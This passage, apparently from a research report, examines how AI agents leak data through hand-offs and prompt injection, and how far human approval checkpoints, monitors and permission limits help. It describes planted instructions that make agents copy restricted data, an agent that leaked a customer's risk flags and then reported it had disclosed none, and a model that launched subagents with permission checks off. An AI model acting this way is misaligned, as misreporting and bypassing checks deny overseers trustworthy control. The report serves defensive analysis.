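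Oversharing can also send data straight to an outsider. In June 2026, the AI safety institutes of Singapore and Korea published *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, a joint test by Baek, Noh and colleagues of 12 ordinary office tasks with no attacker. The tasks included welcoming new employees, handling refunds and writing public help pages from internal records. The test shows how well a single agent judges what another party should receive, which an agent in a chain also has to judge. It doesn't directly measure hand-offs, because each agent worked alone with its tools.

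The institutes tested the same three models, which they don't name, in two separately built environments, with ten runs of each task. No model completed every task correctly and safely. Within each institute's set of six tasks, the share of runs that met every criterion ranged from 16.7 to 58.3 percent in Singapore's environment and from 15 to 35 percent in Korea's. Most failures were partial, since the agents met at least 80 percent of the individual safety criteria. On the same six tasks, one model met every criterion in 58.3 percent of runs in Singapore's environment and 35 percent in Korea's, so these rates depend on the environment as well as the model.

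Agents can complete a task correctly and still mishandle data. In one task, a customer with a delayed laptop pressed the agent for the supplier's name and prices, which the agent was not allowed to share. In Singapore's environment, two of the models handled the order correctly in every run but also failed at least one safety criterion each time.

In a refund task, an agent noted in its reasoning that it must not reveal the customer's internal risk flags. It then sent the customer a message listing them, and afterwards reported that it had not disclosed any. A supervisor who relied on the agent's own account would have missed the leak. Baek and colleagues conclude that supervisors should check what an agent did through its tools.

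### Filtering the messages between agents

In a test without attackers, El Yagoubi and colleagues found that a privacy instruction in the prompt reduced leaks in final outputs from 48 to 19 percent of runs, but leaks in internal channels (the messages between agents and the memory they share) only from 31 to 29 percent. A filter on the final output nearly eliminated leaks there but had no effect on internal leaks, because it checked only the final output.

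The researchers then built a filter for the internal channels. Before a message reached another agent or an entry went into shared memory, the filter masked every private field the task did not require. They tested it on 120 scenarios, two-thirds of which included an attack, using two common frameworks for building agents. Internal leakage fell from 31.5 to 2.4 percent. The agents' task success rate fell from 78.6 to 73.9 percent, mostly in scenarios where one agent legitimately needed data from another. With so few scenarios, the true drop in task success could plausibly be anywhere from about 1 to 8 percentage points.

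This result suggests that a filter can stop such leaks without anyone approving messages. The filter checked the data rather than the wording of requests. It might also have stopped the thefts in *OMNI-LEAK*, since no question about departments requires a social security number. Naik and colleagues did not test any defences, but they recommend a monitor or filter at every exchange between agents, with a way to alert a person to suspicious activity.

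But the filter had a list of permitted fields for each scenario, written in advance by specialists, and the researchers used the same lists to decide what counted as a leak. A company would have to write lists for its own tasks and keep them up to date. A list that permits too much lets data through, while one that permits too little can stop useful work. In a separate set of 50 scenarios, a blanket ban on sharing sensitive data between agents reduced task success to between 35 and 65 percent. Information-flow control, which labels the data itself, is another way to decide what may pass.

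### How much better newer models resist

Developers now publish figures on prompt injection in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports that the model resisted 99.79 percent of indirect attacks, up from 96.23 percent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Failures fell from about one attack in 27 to one in 476. The attacks came from GPT-Red, an automated attacker that OpenAI also uses in training, so Astra may do less well against other styles of attack.

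Anthropic's models have improved as well. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded against Claude Opus 5 in 129 scenarios where it controlled a web browser using Anthropic's own software. In a more general test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers given 15 attempts succeeded 2 percent of the time, down from 5.5 percent with Opus 4.8.

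These figures depend heavily on the number of attempts. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that attacks on an older model, in an earlier Gray Swan benchmark, succeeded 4.7 percent of the time with one attempt, 33.6 percent within ten and 63 percent within 100. In one test from Anthropic's February 2026 system card, VentureBeat reported, the success rate was 17.8 percent for a single attempt. Within 200 attempts, it was 78.6 percent without extra safeguards and 57.1 percent with them.

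The Opus 4.5 figures also show a weakness in the calculation for the 100-person company, which treats attempts as independent. If every attempt had an independent 4.7 percent chance, at least one of 100 attempts would succeed more than 99 percent of the time, but the actual figure was 63 percent. Attacks on some targets evidently kept failing however often the attacker tried. Similarly, a planted text that has failed many times in one company probably doesn't work well on that company's system, so repeating it adds less risk than the formula implies.

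Astra's failure rate of one in 476 is close to the one in 500 in that calculation, but the two rates measure different things. OpenAI used an automated attacker built to defeat its models, while Naik and colleagues used ten fairly simple texts, and Astra might well resist all ten. If 100 employees a day each exposed Astra to an attack that worked one time in 476, the company could still expect a successful attack within five days. But an attack that succeeds in OpenAI's test need not end in stolen data. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* similarly notes that Sol's results are rates of successful attempts in test environments, not the probability of a breach in real use.

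The leak rates in *OMNI-LEAK* are therefore probably much too high for a system that uses a model like Astra throughout. They are more relevant to a system in which an older or smaller model still does some of the reading, because a strong orchestrator did little to protect a weak reader. Resistance to planted instructions also does not prevent oversharing, which involves no attacker. On oversharing, OpenAI reports only that in realistic workplace tests Astra is significantly less likely than Sol to take actions such as accessing more than it should.

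An agent that receives a request from another agent often cannot check who authorised it. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a LessWrong review of the system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic released in September 2026, says that the model's resistance to indirect injection has improved but that accepting unverifiable claims of authorisation is a relative weakness. In fewer than one in 10,000 cases, the model launched subagents with their permission checks switched off. The database agent's message to the orchestrator in *OMNI-LEAK* was also an unverifiable claim of authorisation. Such messages are becoming more numerous. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, the product page for a newer model, says that it can coordinate more than a thousand subagents. A single job could then involve more hand-offs than the 100-person company makes in a day, though most would not carry an attacker's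 text.

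## Do people stop a leak when asked to approve it?

People stop some leaks, and how many depends a lot on what the approval request shows them. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) asked 80 people to approve or refuse actions that an AI agent proposed. People who saw an ordinary approval request let through 55 percent of the harmful actions. People who also saw where the data had come from, and what the action would do with it, let through 24 percent. But half of the requests were harmful. At work, a reviewer might see thousands of harmless requests before a leak appears, which gives them little reason to stay alert.

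### What a reviewer needs to know

To recognise a leak, a reviewer needs to know which data is about to move, where it came from, who will be able to read it, and whether the task needs it. An outgoing email may contain a customer's bank details because the task requires them or because someone is stealing them, and the details look the same in both cases.

In the ServiceNow attack, the administrator's agents copied text from a restricted ticket, INC0000001, into the attacker's ticket, INC0000002. In supervised mode, the administrator would have had to approve that edit. ServiceNow's *Use an AI agent action* describes a process that pauses until a support employee has reviewed the agent's conversation in a panel. ServiceNow's *In-product experience for agentic workflows* describes job cards that show only the current or final message until the user opens them to read the earlier steps. An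 administrator who relied on a short message might see only the information in the middle column of this table.

| The reviewer needs to know | What a short request might show | What would reveal the leak |
|---|---|---|
| Which data is moving | An update to the description of INC0000002 | The full new text |
| Where it came from | Nothing | The text comes from INC0000001 |
| Who will be able to read it | Nothing beyond the ticket number | The owner of INC0000002, who has no right to open INC0000001 |
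| Whether the task needs it | The administrator did ask the agent to work on this ticket | Sorting one ticket doesn't require copying in another's text |

Showing the full text would help, but perhaps not enough. The administrator is allowed to read both tickets, so nothing in the text would look forbidden. To object, the administrator would have to notice that the text came from another ticket and remember that this ticket's owner can't open that one. A request to read INC0000001 would have been a better clue, but help-desk agents have good reasons to look up related tickets, and reading one leaks nothing by itself. AppOmni recommends supervised mode but reports no test of whether users would notice the leak.

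### Harmless steps that add up to a leak

Hossain and colleagues give a similar example. A user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send only the summary totals to an outside auditor. Instructions planted in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv, which it then asks for permission to send to the auditor. The user has approved the auditor and allowed the agent to send files, and the file has an ordinary name, so only the file's history shows that sending it would break the user's rule.

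The researchers call this a cumulative authorisation failure, in which an action that is acceptable by itself completes a sequence the user has forbidden. Reviewers who approve actions one at a time miss it because the evidence is in earlier steps. A reviewer could read a log of those steps, but would have to work out which ones matter.

In the experiment, 20 people used each of four displays, and each person judged six good requests and six harmful ones. The first display gave a short description of the action. The second added the exact details of the tool call. The third added the user's original instructions and a full log in time order. The fourth contained the same facts as the third but arranged them around the consequence of approval. In the invoice example, a sentence just above the buttons stated that the attachment was built from raw invoice rows and that approval would send it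 to the auditor. The reviewer could open the log entries behind that sentence but still had to decide whether the action broke the rule.

| What the reviewer saw | Harmful requests approved | Good requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 8.3% |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 10.0% |
| Details, original instructions and full log | 32.5% | 12.5% |
| The same facts, arranged around the consequence | 24.2% | 14.2% |

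Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers facts they had lacked. The benefit of rearranging those facts is less certain. After adjusting for differences between people and scenarios, Hossain and colleagues estimated that the rearrangement reduced harmful approvals by 7.9 percentage points, but the plausible range was from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase. When the harm depended on a chain of steps, reviewers approved 7 of 30 harmful requests with each display. A leak that passes through several agents could easily involve such a chain.

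Reviewers also missed violations that were visible in the request itself, such as a forbidden recipient. They approved 10 of 40 such violations when shown the full log and 7 of 40 when shown the consequence display.

The consequence display depends on a software monitor that records what the agent's tools do. Whenever the agent writes a file, the monitor treats the file as possibly containing data from every input used to make it, so report.csv stays linked to the raw invoices. Before the agent takes an action with outside effects, the monitor compares that history with the user's instructions and returns "allowed", "violation" or "unknown". The display doesn't rely on the agent's own account, which matters because attackers can make approval requests misleading.

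The researchers also tested the monitor without people. It flagged 107 of 120 harmful actions (89.2 percent) and 5 of 120 good ones. When they let it block both violations and unknowns, one agent carried out a harmful action in 6 of 120 runs instead of 52, and a second agent in 7 instead of 58. Each agent completed four fewer good tasks out of 120. Both agents used small models, and the monitor had a complete record of their actions. When part of the record was missing, it detected 64 percent of the cumulative violations instead of 86 percent.

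### What people overlook while doing other work

Hossain's participants had no task except to approve or refuse. An employee who uses an agent is usually trying to finish another task, and people in that position seem to notice much less.

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure?*, had 303 people work with agents that an attacker had compromised. Each person did three ordinary tasks, such as choosing a job candidate or answering email, and saw one of three kinds of warning. Afterwards the researchers asked whether anything about the agent's output had seemed unusual or questionable. With a single notice at the start, people noticed something in 8.6 percent of cases. This rose to 20 percent with a reminder beside every answer, and to 25 percent with an alert that appeared when the output was suspicious and stopped the work until the user acknowledged it.

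In the email task, a malicious message made the agent send out private information in a reply and then delete the evidence. The interrupting alert raised the rate only from 9.3 to 15 percent. It did far better when people could easily check the result. In a web search task, for example, it raised the rate from 9.8 to 50 percent. Li and colleagues conclude that an interruption helps only if the user can easily verify the problem. This seems plausible, but the samples are small and the paper gives conflicting group sizes. If 60 people saw the alert, as the results tables show, about 20 of them did the email task, and 15 percent of them is three people.

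The study also measured only what people noticed while working. Participants weren't asked to approve the email before it went out, so a checkpoint that showed them the message might help more of them notice the attack. Some of those who missed it took the warnings as a sign that the system was well protected, and trusted it more.

An older study, *Privacy Leakage Overshadowed by Views of AI* (Zhang, Guo and Li, 2024), did show people the leaking message. It asked 300 people to write a reply or a social media post, then compare it with an agent's version that disclosed something sensitive. In one scenario, the user's mother asked how work was going, and the agent's reply included confidential company information. The survey did not mention privacy until people had chosen, and 48 percent preferred the agent's version or thought both were good.

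Participants later rated how harmful each disclosure was. By those ratings, the rate of harmful disclosure was 15.7 percent in their own drafts. It would have risen to 38.4 percent if the agent's version had gone out whenever they preferred it, and to 55 percent if it had also gone out whenever they liked both. Many judged the writing by its tone or catchy wording.

The models that wrote those messages are now old, and current agents may write fewer like them. The finding is about the readers, though, who could see both the data and the recipient but weren't looking for harm. They often recognised it once somebody pointed it out. Someone whose job is to prevent leaks would presumably do better, but an employee who wants an email to go out is more like Zhang's participants.

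### Approval fatigue and its remedies

Approval fatigue is the decline in attention that comes from answering many approval requests. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the AI search company Perplexity both identify it as a core vulnerability, because people who get used to the requests start approving them without scrutiny. Both companies have seen many approvals, but they also have a commercial interest in agents that ask less often.

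Few studies measure fatigue directly. Hossain's sessions lasted about 20 minutes, too short to show much. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) offer some evidence from programming in *Looks Fine to Me*. They gave 36 people a coding agent that sometimes wrote faulty code. Automatic checks caught some of the faults but not others. Participants knew that the checks covered only basic functions, but they found and fixed only 28 of the 71 faults that passed the checks. In 79 percent of the cases where they missed a fault, they rated their confidence that the code was right at 4 or 5 out of 5.

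Any extra attention after a visible failure may have faded within about one task. Participants caught 12 of the 24 hidden faults that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of the 11 that came after one correct task in between. This evidence is weak, because only six people contributed to the second figure and, overall, participants did no better after a visible failure than before one.

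In this study, advanced programmers fixed 57 percent of the hidden faults and beginners 17 percent, but experience with AI agents didn't help. Among Li's participants, technical professionals noticed slightly fewer attacks than other people. Expertise probably helps most when the error is in the expert's own subject. An experienced help-desk worker would know whether a ticket was in the right category, but might not think to ask who else could read it.

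Approval requests often make careful review difficult. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) examined 21 agent products as of April 2026 and found that 15 asked for approval while the agent was running. Some, such as ChatGPT's Actions feature, asked little more than whether to allow the action. Many showed the raw command, which a programmer can judge but most other people can't. Some products showed a full before-and-after comparison for file edits, or a plan of the whole job when the plan needed approval, but most requests were for single commands and showed the least detail.

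A single programming task could produce dozens of approval requests, so the products also offered ways to reduce their number. Wang and colleagues argue that every remedy then in use had a drawback.

| Remedy | How it reduces requests | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| "Always allow" | Applies one approval to all later actions of the same kind | Each click permanently widens what the agent can do unasked |
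| Sandbox | Approves whatever stays inside a closed-off area | Protection depends on someone having drawn the boundary correctly |
| Plan approval | Replaces many decisions with one | The reviewer no longer sees each action in detail |
| Session-wide approval | Covers a whole session with one grant | The user loses the chance to refuse later actions |
| Full auto-run | Removes the requests | The checkpoint itself |

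Anthropic found that a sandbox cut approval requests in Claude Code by 84 percent. But a sandbox that only kept data inside ServiceNow's platform would not have stopped Costello's attack, because the stolen text never left the platform. An administrator who had clicked "always allow" for ticket updates would not have seen the approval request either.

Wang and colleagues prefer a sixth remedy, in which software estimates the risk of each action and requests approval only for the dangerous ones. They cite a research system, RTBAS, that stopped every targeted attack in its tests and reduced usefulness by only 2 percent. None of the 21 products used it. Its weakness is that nobody reviews an action that the software wrongly rates as safe.

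### When leaks are rare

When leaks are rare, even an attentive reviewer can stop many more good requests than leaks. Suppose, for illustration, that one request in 2,000 would leak data, and that a reviewer stops 70 percent of leaks and wrongly stops 1 percent of good requests. Out of 2,000 requests, the reviewer would stop about 20 good ones and have a 70 percent chance of stopping the one leak. On average, that is about 29 good requests stopped for each leak stopped.

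The share of refusals that are correct is *pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*), where *p* is the share of requests that are leaks, *d* is the share of leaks that the reviewer stops, and *f* is the share of good requests that the reviewer wrongly stops. Here that is about 3 percent. A reviewer who checked each refusal would find that nearly all were mistakes, and might reasonably learn to refuse less often.

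Someone who approved every request would make one mistake in 2,000 and be right 99.95 percent of the time, while the careful reviewer would be right about 99 percent of the time. A manager who judged reviewers only by how often they were right would therefore reward the one who approved everything. This is a poor way to judge them, because a leak can do far more harm than a wrongly halted request. Leaving aside the time spent reading requests, careful review is worthwhile if a leak does more than about 29 times as much harm as a wrongly halted request. The theft of a list of social security numbers surely does far more harm than that.

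The assumed 1 percent rate of refusing good requests is also optimistic. In Hossain's experiment, people refused 8.3 percent of good requests with the ordinary display and 14.2 percent with the consequence display. If one request in 2,000 were a leak, they would refuse about 167 or 283 good requests for each leak that arises. Half the requests in the experiment were harmful, so reviewers were probably quicker to refuse than people would be at work. Hossain and colleagues expect habit to become the main danger when violations are rare. Claude Code's users, who were doing real work, refused 3 percent of requests to permit a single action, or 60 in every 2,000, though they had many reasons for refusing besides security.

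The 70 percent figure applies to each attempt, and the same planted text can cause many attempts. If a reviewer has a 70 percent chance of stopping each attempt, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of two attempts succeeds is 51 percent. A refusal is therefore much more useful if it leads someone to look for the text that caused the request.

### Better displays and fewer requests

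Hossain's results are the best evidence that the problem lies partly in the requests and not only in the people, but better displays do not always help. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. In the first, participants used an agent that listed its steps as it worked. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. For six participants, the agent couldn't find the price of a child's ticket and guessed it, and only three of them noticed.

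The researchers then designed a display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, with links to the evidence. In the final study, 12 new participants judged an agent's answers, half of which were wrong. The new display helped them find errors faster, but accuracy rose only from 72.9 to 77.1 percent. The published breakdown implies that participants caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with each display, and that the gain came from rejecting fewer correct ones. When participants accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence was 3.6 out of 7 with the old display and 4.8 with the new one. The new display marked requirements as complete with green ticks even when the agent was wrong about them, and the researchers suspect that the ticks contributed to the false confidence.

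The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Grunde-McLaughlin's participants could already see the full list of steps, so the new display mainly organised information they had. In Hossain's study, the clearest gains came from supplying missing facts, and the benefit of rearranging them was also uncertain. A company that wants its reviewers to stop leaks should probably show them where the data came from and who would newly be able to read it before working on the layout.

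Feedback may also help. Dissanayake's participants saw how their first three solutions had performed before they began the second three. They fixed 28 percent of the hidden faults in the first round and 51 percent in the second, although practice may explain some of the improvement. Li and colleagues recommend training people with simulated attacks. With the two stronger warnings, more than 90 percent of the participants who had noticed an attack said they would be more cautious in future, but the study did not test whether they were.

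The case for fewer requests is more indirect. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends letting an agent finish a unit of work and then showing all the changes together, because people can judge related actions better as a group. A grouped review might have exposed the ServiceNow leak, since the reviewer would have seen the read from one ticket beside the write to another. But to stop the leak, the review would have to happen before the write took effect.

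Dhanorkar and Passi (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers and found that, besides approving actions, they set limits in advance, planned the work with the agent, watched it as it ran and reviewed the results. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) cites a comparison of ways to oversee agents that operate a computer. The choice of method affected how many problematic actions users encountered more than it affected their ability to correct them. If that holds generally, it may be easier to keep harmful requests away from reviewers than to make reviewers better at spotting them.

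Wang and colleagues would still keep a person in the loop, because an agent's instructions never contain everything the user wants. A stronger model can't supply a preference the user never expressed. This is a good reason to ask a person whether a task needs some piece of data. It is a weaker reason to ask about facts that software already holds, such as who can open INC0000001.

Software and human review can be combined, with the software passing only doubtful requests to a person. Suppose Hossain's monitor screened the 2,000 requests and sent on everything it marked as a violation or unknown. At the rates in the researchers' test, about 117 good requests would reach the reviewer, and the leak would reach them 94 percent of the time. If the reviewer still stopped 70 percent of the leaks they saw and 1 percent of the good requests, they would wrongly stop about one good request instead of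 20, and the share of all leaks stopped would fall only from 70 to 66 percent. The reviewer might not match those rates, because the good requests they saw would be the ones that looked most like leaks.

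## How much automation does a human checkpoint cost?

Even a reviewer who caught every leak would slow agents down. The delay depends mainly on how many actions need approval and how long each request waits before someone reads it. In the example below, requiring approval for every action turns a 10-minute job into a 100-minute one, while requiring it for only two actions adds less than five minutes. Most of the real measurements come from software development, and much less is known about help desks and other office work.

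### Waiting costs more than reading

If a task stops for approval *n* times, it takes

*T* = *M* + *n*(*w* + *r*),

where *M* is the machine time, *w* is the average wait before someone opens a request, and *r* is the time that person needs to read it and decide. Suppose an agent takes 40 actions in 10 minutes of machine time, each request waits 2 minutes, and reading it takes 15 seconds. These inputs are illustrative, not measurements.

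| | No approvals | Two actions approved | All 40 approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to finish the task | 10 min | 14.5 min | 100 min |
| Time spent waiting | 0 | 4 min | 80 min |
| Reviewer's reading time | 0 | 30 sec | 10 min |
| Tasks one reviewer can clear in eight hours | No limit | 960 | 48 |

Approving every action adds 90 minutes to the task, and requests spend 80 of those minutes waiting for review. Halving the wait would save 40 minutes, while doubling the reviewer's reading speed would save only 5.

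A delay like this can wipe out the agent's advantage in speed. *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (2025) compared agents and people on the same tasks across several occupations and found that agents took 88 percent less time on the tasks that both completed. By that ratio, a person would need about 85 minutes for the 10-minute job, so an agent that needed approval for every action would finish later than the person. It would still save labour, since the reviewer spends only 10 minutes reading.

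The formula assumes that an agent does nothing while it waits. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, model agents that can work on other parts of a task while a question is pending, and find that an agent can do better by asking early if it has other work left. Asking early would help with some approvals, but a request to send an email often comes at the end of a task, when the agent has nothing else to do.

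The wait can be much longer than 2 minutes at night. An agent that reaches its only checkpoint at 7 p.m. may sit idle until 9 a.m., a 14-hour delay for 15 seconds of reading. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) describes five research runs that didn't need a person present. The agents worked for 6.5 to 11.7 active hours before producing a first draft, without requesting permission, and when a run hit a usage limit, a second agent restarted it. A checkpoint one hour into a run could have stopped the work until morning.

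### One reviewer and many agents

At 15 seconds each, a reviewer can clear 1,920 requests in eight hours, enough for 48 of the 40-action tasks. One agent would also take eight hours to do those tasks, so a full-time employee who approved every action could keep up with just one agent working continuously. With two approvals per task, the employee could keep up with 20. The reviewer's attention therefore limits the gain from adding agents. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) compares this kind of limit to Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that the part of a job that cannot be split caps the gain from adding processors.

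A reviewer can't work at full capacity without a long queue forming. In a standard queueing model, where requests arrive at random and reading times vary widely, the average wait is *r* × *u*/(1 − *u*), where *r* is the average reading time and *u* is the share of time the reviewer is busy. If readings average 15 seconds, requests wait an average of 15 seconds when the reviewer is busy half the time, over 2 minutes at 90 percent and about 25 minutes at 99 percent. Fast approval therefore requires reviewers with time to spare, which adds a staff cost beyond the time spent reading. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends setting a maximum load per reviewer and, when requests exceed it, slowing the system, pausing low-priority agents or adding reviewers.

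Better scheduling can recover some of the loss. Wang, Liu and Wang show that the best question to answer first depends on everything else in the queue, because answering one question delays the rest. In their simulations, a scheduling method that accounts for this cut total costs by 18 to 31 percent on average, compared with three common rules for deciding when to ask.

Most people don't yet run enough agents to reach these limits. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz et al., 2026) studied how people used Codex, OpenAI's agent for programming and other work, during a week in June 2026. About two-thirds of users in outside organisations never had two agents working at once. Among OpenAI's own staff, only 11 percent kept to one at a time, and 29 percent had five or more running at some point. The median employee's agents ran for a combined 2.5 hours a day, but at the 99th percentile they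 ran for about 71 hours. If reading takes as long as the agents' work, as in the example above, approving every action at the 99th percentile would take about 71 hours of reading a day.

Better tools may raise the number of agents one person can supervise. In a test of *ParallelPilot* (2026), a tool for coordinating several coding agents, people ran 3.25 agents at once on average, about one more than without it.

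### What happened when output doubled

The best evidence on review under pressure comes from a single software company. In June 2025 its chief technology officer asked engineers to use AI to double the number of pull requests they each completed. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracks 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. A colleague normally reviews a pull request before it joins the shared code, so this checkpoint applies to a finished piece of work and requires much less human involvement than approving each action.

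Output per active developer did double, reaching 2.09 times its earlier level after ten months. The total number of pull requests more than tripled, while the number of people reviewing them grew by half, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The company coped mainly by reviewing less:

| | Before | By spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests that a person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests on which a reviewer wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
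| Pull requests that software reviewed | 19% | 84% |

Approvals without comment held steady at about half of all pull requests, so they made up a growing share of the human reviews that remained. Careful review also stayed slow. Among merged pull requests that received a written comment, the slowest tenth at first took more than about 63 hours from first commit to merge. That threshold peaked near 114 hours and was still around 73 in 2026. These times include writing the code, but they suggest that a 2-minute wait is optimistic when reviewers have other work. Changes the company labelled AI-authored took about 20 percent longer than others to get from first human review to merge, even after He and colleagues adjusted for author, month and size.

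Less human review did not lead to an obvious drop in quality. The share of pull requests that undid earlier work fell slightly, and bug fixes did not become disproportionately common after AI-authored changes. This is some evidence that part of the company's earlier review was unnecessary. It is weak evidence about leaks, because an unnoticed theft would not prompt anyone to revert a change, and the researchers had no data on security incidents.

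Automated review does not necessarily make the work easier for the remaining human reviewers, either. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) surveyed 2,590 people at a large software company, most of them engineers. The median respondent spent 6 to 10 hours a week on review. Those who used AI to help with review reported no less difficulty keeping up than those who did not.

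### How checkpoints disappear

When approval is slow, people tend to switch it off. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes 10,000 actions by coding agents inside OpenAI. A sandbox let most of them run without approval, but manual approval would still have interrupted someone 720 times. At the illustrative rates above, that means 27 hours of delay, including three hours of reading. OpenAI found that some frustrated users removed the restrictions, while a "sizable minority" let the agent run any command beginning with the word "python", which covers almost anything a programmer might want to do. A checkpoint that causes too much delay can therefore leave a company with less protection than one that interrupts people less and stays switched on.

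In Anthropic's study of agent autonomy, experienced users of Claude Code individually approved fewer actions. Half of the agent's turns last less than about 45 seconds, so a user who is already watching loses little by answering a request. But the 99.9th percentile of turn length rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, and frequent approvals would interrupt work that long.

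Among Anthropic's business customers, some form of human involvement appeared in 87 percent of tool calls on the simplest tasks but only 67 percent on the most complex. Anthropic suggests that approving each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows, which is what the formula predicts. But it also means that people are least involved where an agent has the most opportunities to go wrong. (The percentages are upper limits, because Claude's classification sometimes found human involvement where there was none.)

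Human intervention can fall while an agent's work improves. Between August and December 2025, the average number of interventions per session among Anthropic's staff fell from 5.4 to 3.3, while the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. Anthropic concludes that requiring approval of every action would create friction without necessarily making agents safer, but it did not measure leaks in this study.

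Microsoft has loosened approval requirements by type of task for its Azure SRE Agent, which investigates and repairs faults in systems running on the company's cloud. In July 2025, a person had to approve any action the agent took on a user's behalf. By March 2026, customers could choose between review and autonomous modes, and incident response plans defaulted to review. By June, the default was autonomous. Microsoft's current guide, *Run Modes*, recommends autonomy for test systems, daily health checks and cost reports, but it still recommends review for security alerts and, contrary to the new default, for incidents in live systems.

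The guide advises customers to start in review mode, watch what the agent proposes for two to four weeks, and switch to autonomous mode for the kinds of request they always approve. This is a sensible way to check how well the agent handles routine faults but a poor test of security, because an attack may not occur in those weeks and reviewers may be approving every request only out of approval fatigue.

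Review mode also covers only operations on Azure infrastructure, such as restarting a service. The agent can still send an email or post to Teams, Microsoft's workplace chat service, without approval unless the customer adds a separate rule. A company could accept slower repairs for safety and still leave open the routes a data thief would use.

### What the delay buys

A human checkpoint can improve the work as well as guard against theft, so the lost automation shouldn't be attributed to security alone. *SPOQ* (2026), which describes a method for sharing programming work among agents, found that defects left in the finished work fell from 0.47 to 0.03 per task when a person helped with the plan. Discussing the plan early wouldn't protect against a malicious instruction that the agent reads later, but the improvement in the work might make up for the lost automation.

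Review can also pay in office work if software picks out the doubtful cases. *MADP* (2026) describes a system that processes business documents and sends 15 percent of them to a person. It compares three ways of doing the job:

| | Time per document | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| People do everything | 120 sec | not given here |
| Software alone | 6 sec | 85% |
| Software, with a person checking 15% | 18 sec | 98.5% |

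The checks triple the processing time, but the work still takes less than a sixth as long as by hand and uses 7 full-time staff instead of 23. The software-only figures represent automated pipelines in general, so the human checks may not account for all of the gain in accuracy.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) sets the cost of review against the harm it prevents. In the model from *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, the expected cost per action can be written as

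*C*(*a*) = (1 − *a*)*c* + *ah*(1 + *βa*),

where *a* is the share of actions that nobody reviews, *c* is the cost of one review, *h* is the basic expected harm from an unreviewed action, and *β* is the extent to which unreviewed errors make one another worse. If errors don't spread (*β* = 0), the cheapest policy is to review everything when *h* is greater than *c* and nothing when it is smaller. If they do spread, the cheapest share to leave unreviewed is (*c* − *h*)/(2*βh*), provided that this falls between 0 and 1. With *h* at 30 percent of *c* and *β* at 1.5, the company should review about 22 percent of actions.

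This model treats all actions as equally dangerous, which makes review look more disruptive than it needs to be. If a company required approval only for the 0.8 percent of tool calls that seemed irreversible in Anthropic's sample, a 40-action task would stop about once in every three runs, and the average delay at the illustrative rates would be 43 seconds. That rule would miss some leaks. The ServiceNow attack leaked data by editing a ticket, which looks reversible.

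### The missing evidence on office work

Nearly half of the tool calls in Anthropic's sample were for software engineering, and no other field accounted for more than a few percent. Code is unusually easy to check because programmers can run it to see whether it works. In law, medicine or finance, checking an agent's answer may take as much expertise as producing it, so 15 seconds could be far too short.

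Some studies that seem to be about business are also about code. *Operationalizing Governed Agentic Workflows in Regulated Finance* (2026) reports a median of two human interventions per request for software changes at a finance-software company. This suggests that a few interventions can be enough, but it doesn't show how long a bank's customers would wait for an approved reply.

Customer service is closer to the work that ServiceNow's agents do. Wang, Liu and Wang cite the restaurant-booking company OpenTable, whose agents pass cases to staff under rules that the company can adjust when it is short of staff. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026) describes a randomised trial in the customer service of Taobao, Alibaba's online marketplace. People in that trial intervene to help resolve a customer's problem, not to decide whether data may leave.

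To estimate how much automation a help desk would lose to a security checkpoint, a company would need to know how long requests wait and how often reviewers change or refuse them. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends recording these figures, partly to show whether approval is more than a formality. *Mandato* (2026), a proposal for software that enforces limits on agents' actions, plans to measure how long people take to confirm an action and how often they abandon the request. Either set of figures would be more informative than the number of approvals alone. If an agent needs approval for every reply to a customer, even a short wait affects every customer, and no replies go out overnight unless staff are there to approve them.

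## Can narrower permissions stop the leak without a person?

Narrower permissions could have stopped the ServiceNow leak without anyone's approval, for example by keeping the two agents apart or by letting them read only the ticket the administrator had asked about. Removing the administrator role alone would not have been enough. Software can check a permission in milliseconds at any hour, so these limits preserve far more of the automation than a human checkpoint does. In one experiment, credentials limited to the task blocked all 1,649 harmful actions that broader credentials let through. But someone has to work out what each task needs, and narrower permissions help little when a task needs both private data and a way to send data out.

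### Places to limit an agent

Permission scoping means applying least privilege to an agent. A company can limit:

- the tools the agent has, so that an agent that sorts tickets has no tool for editing them;
- the records it can read or change, down to a single ticket or field;
- the agents it can call, and those that can call it;
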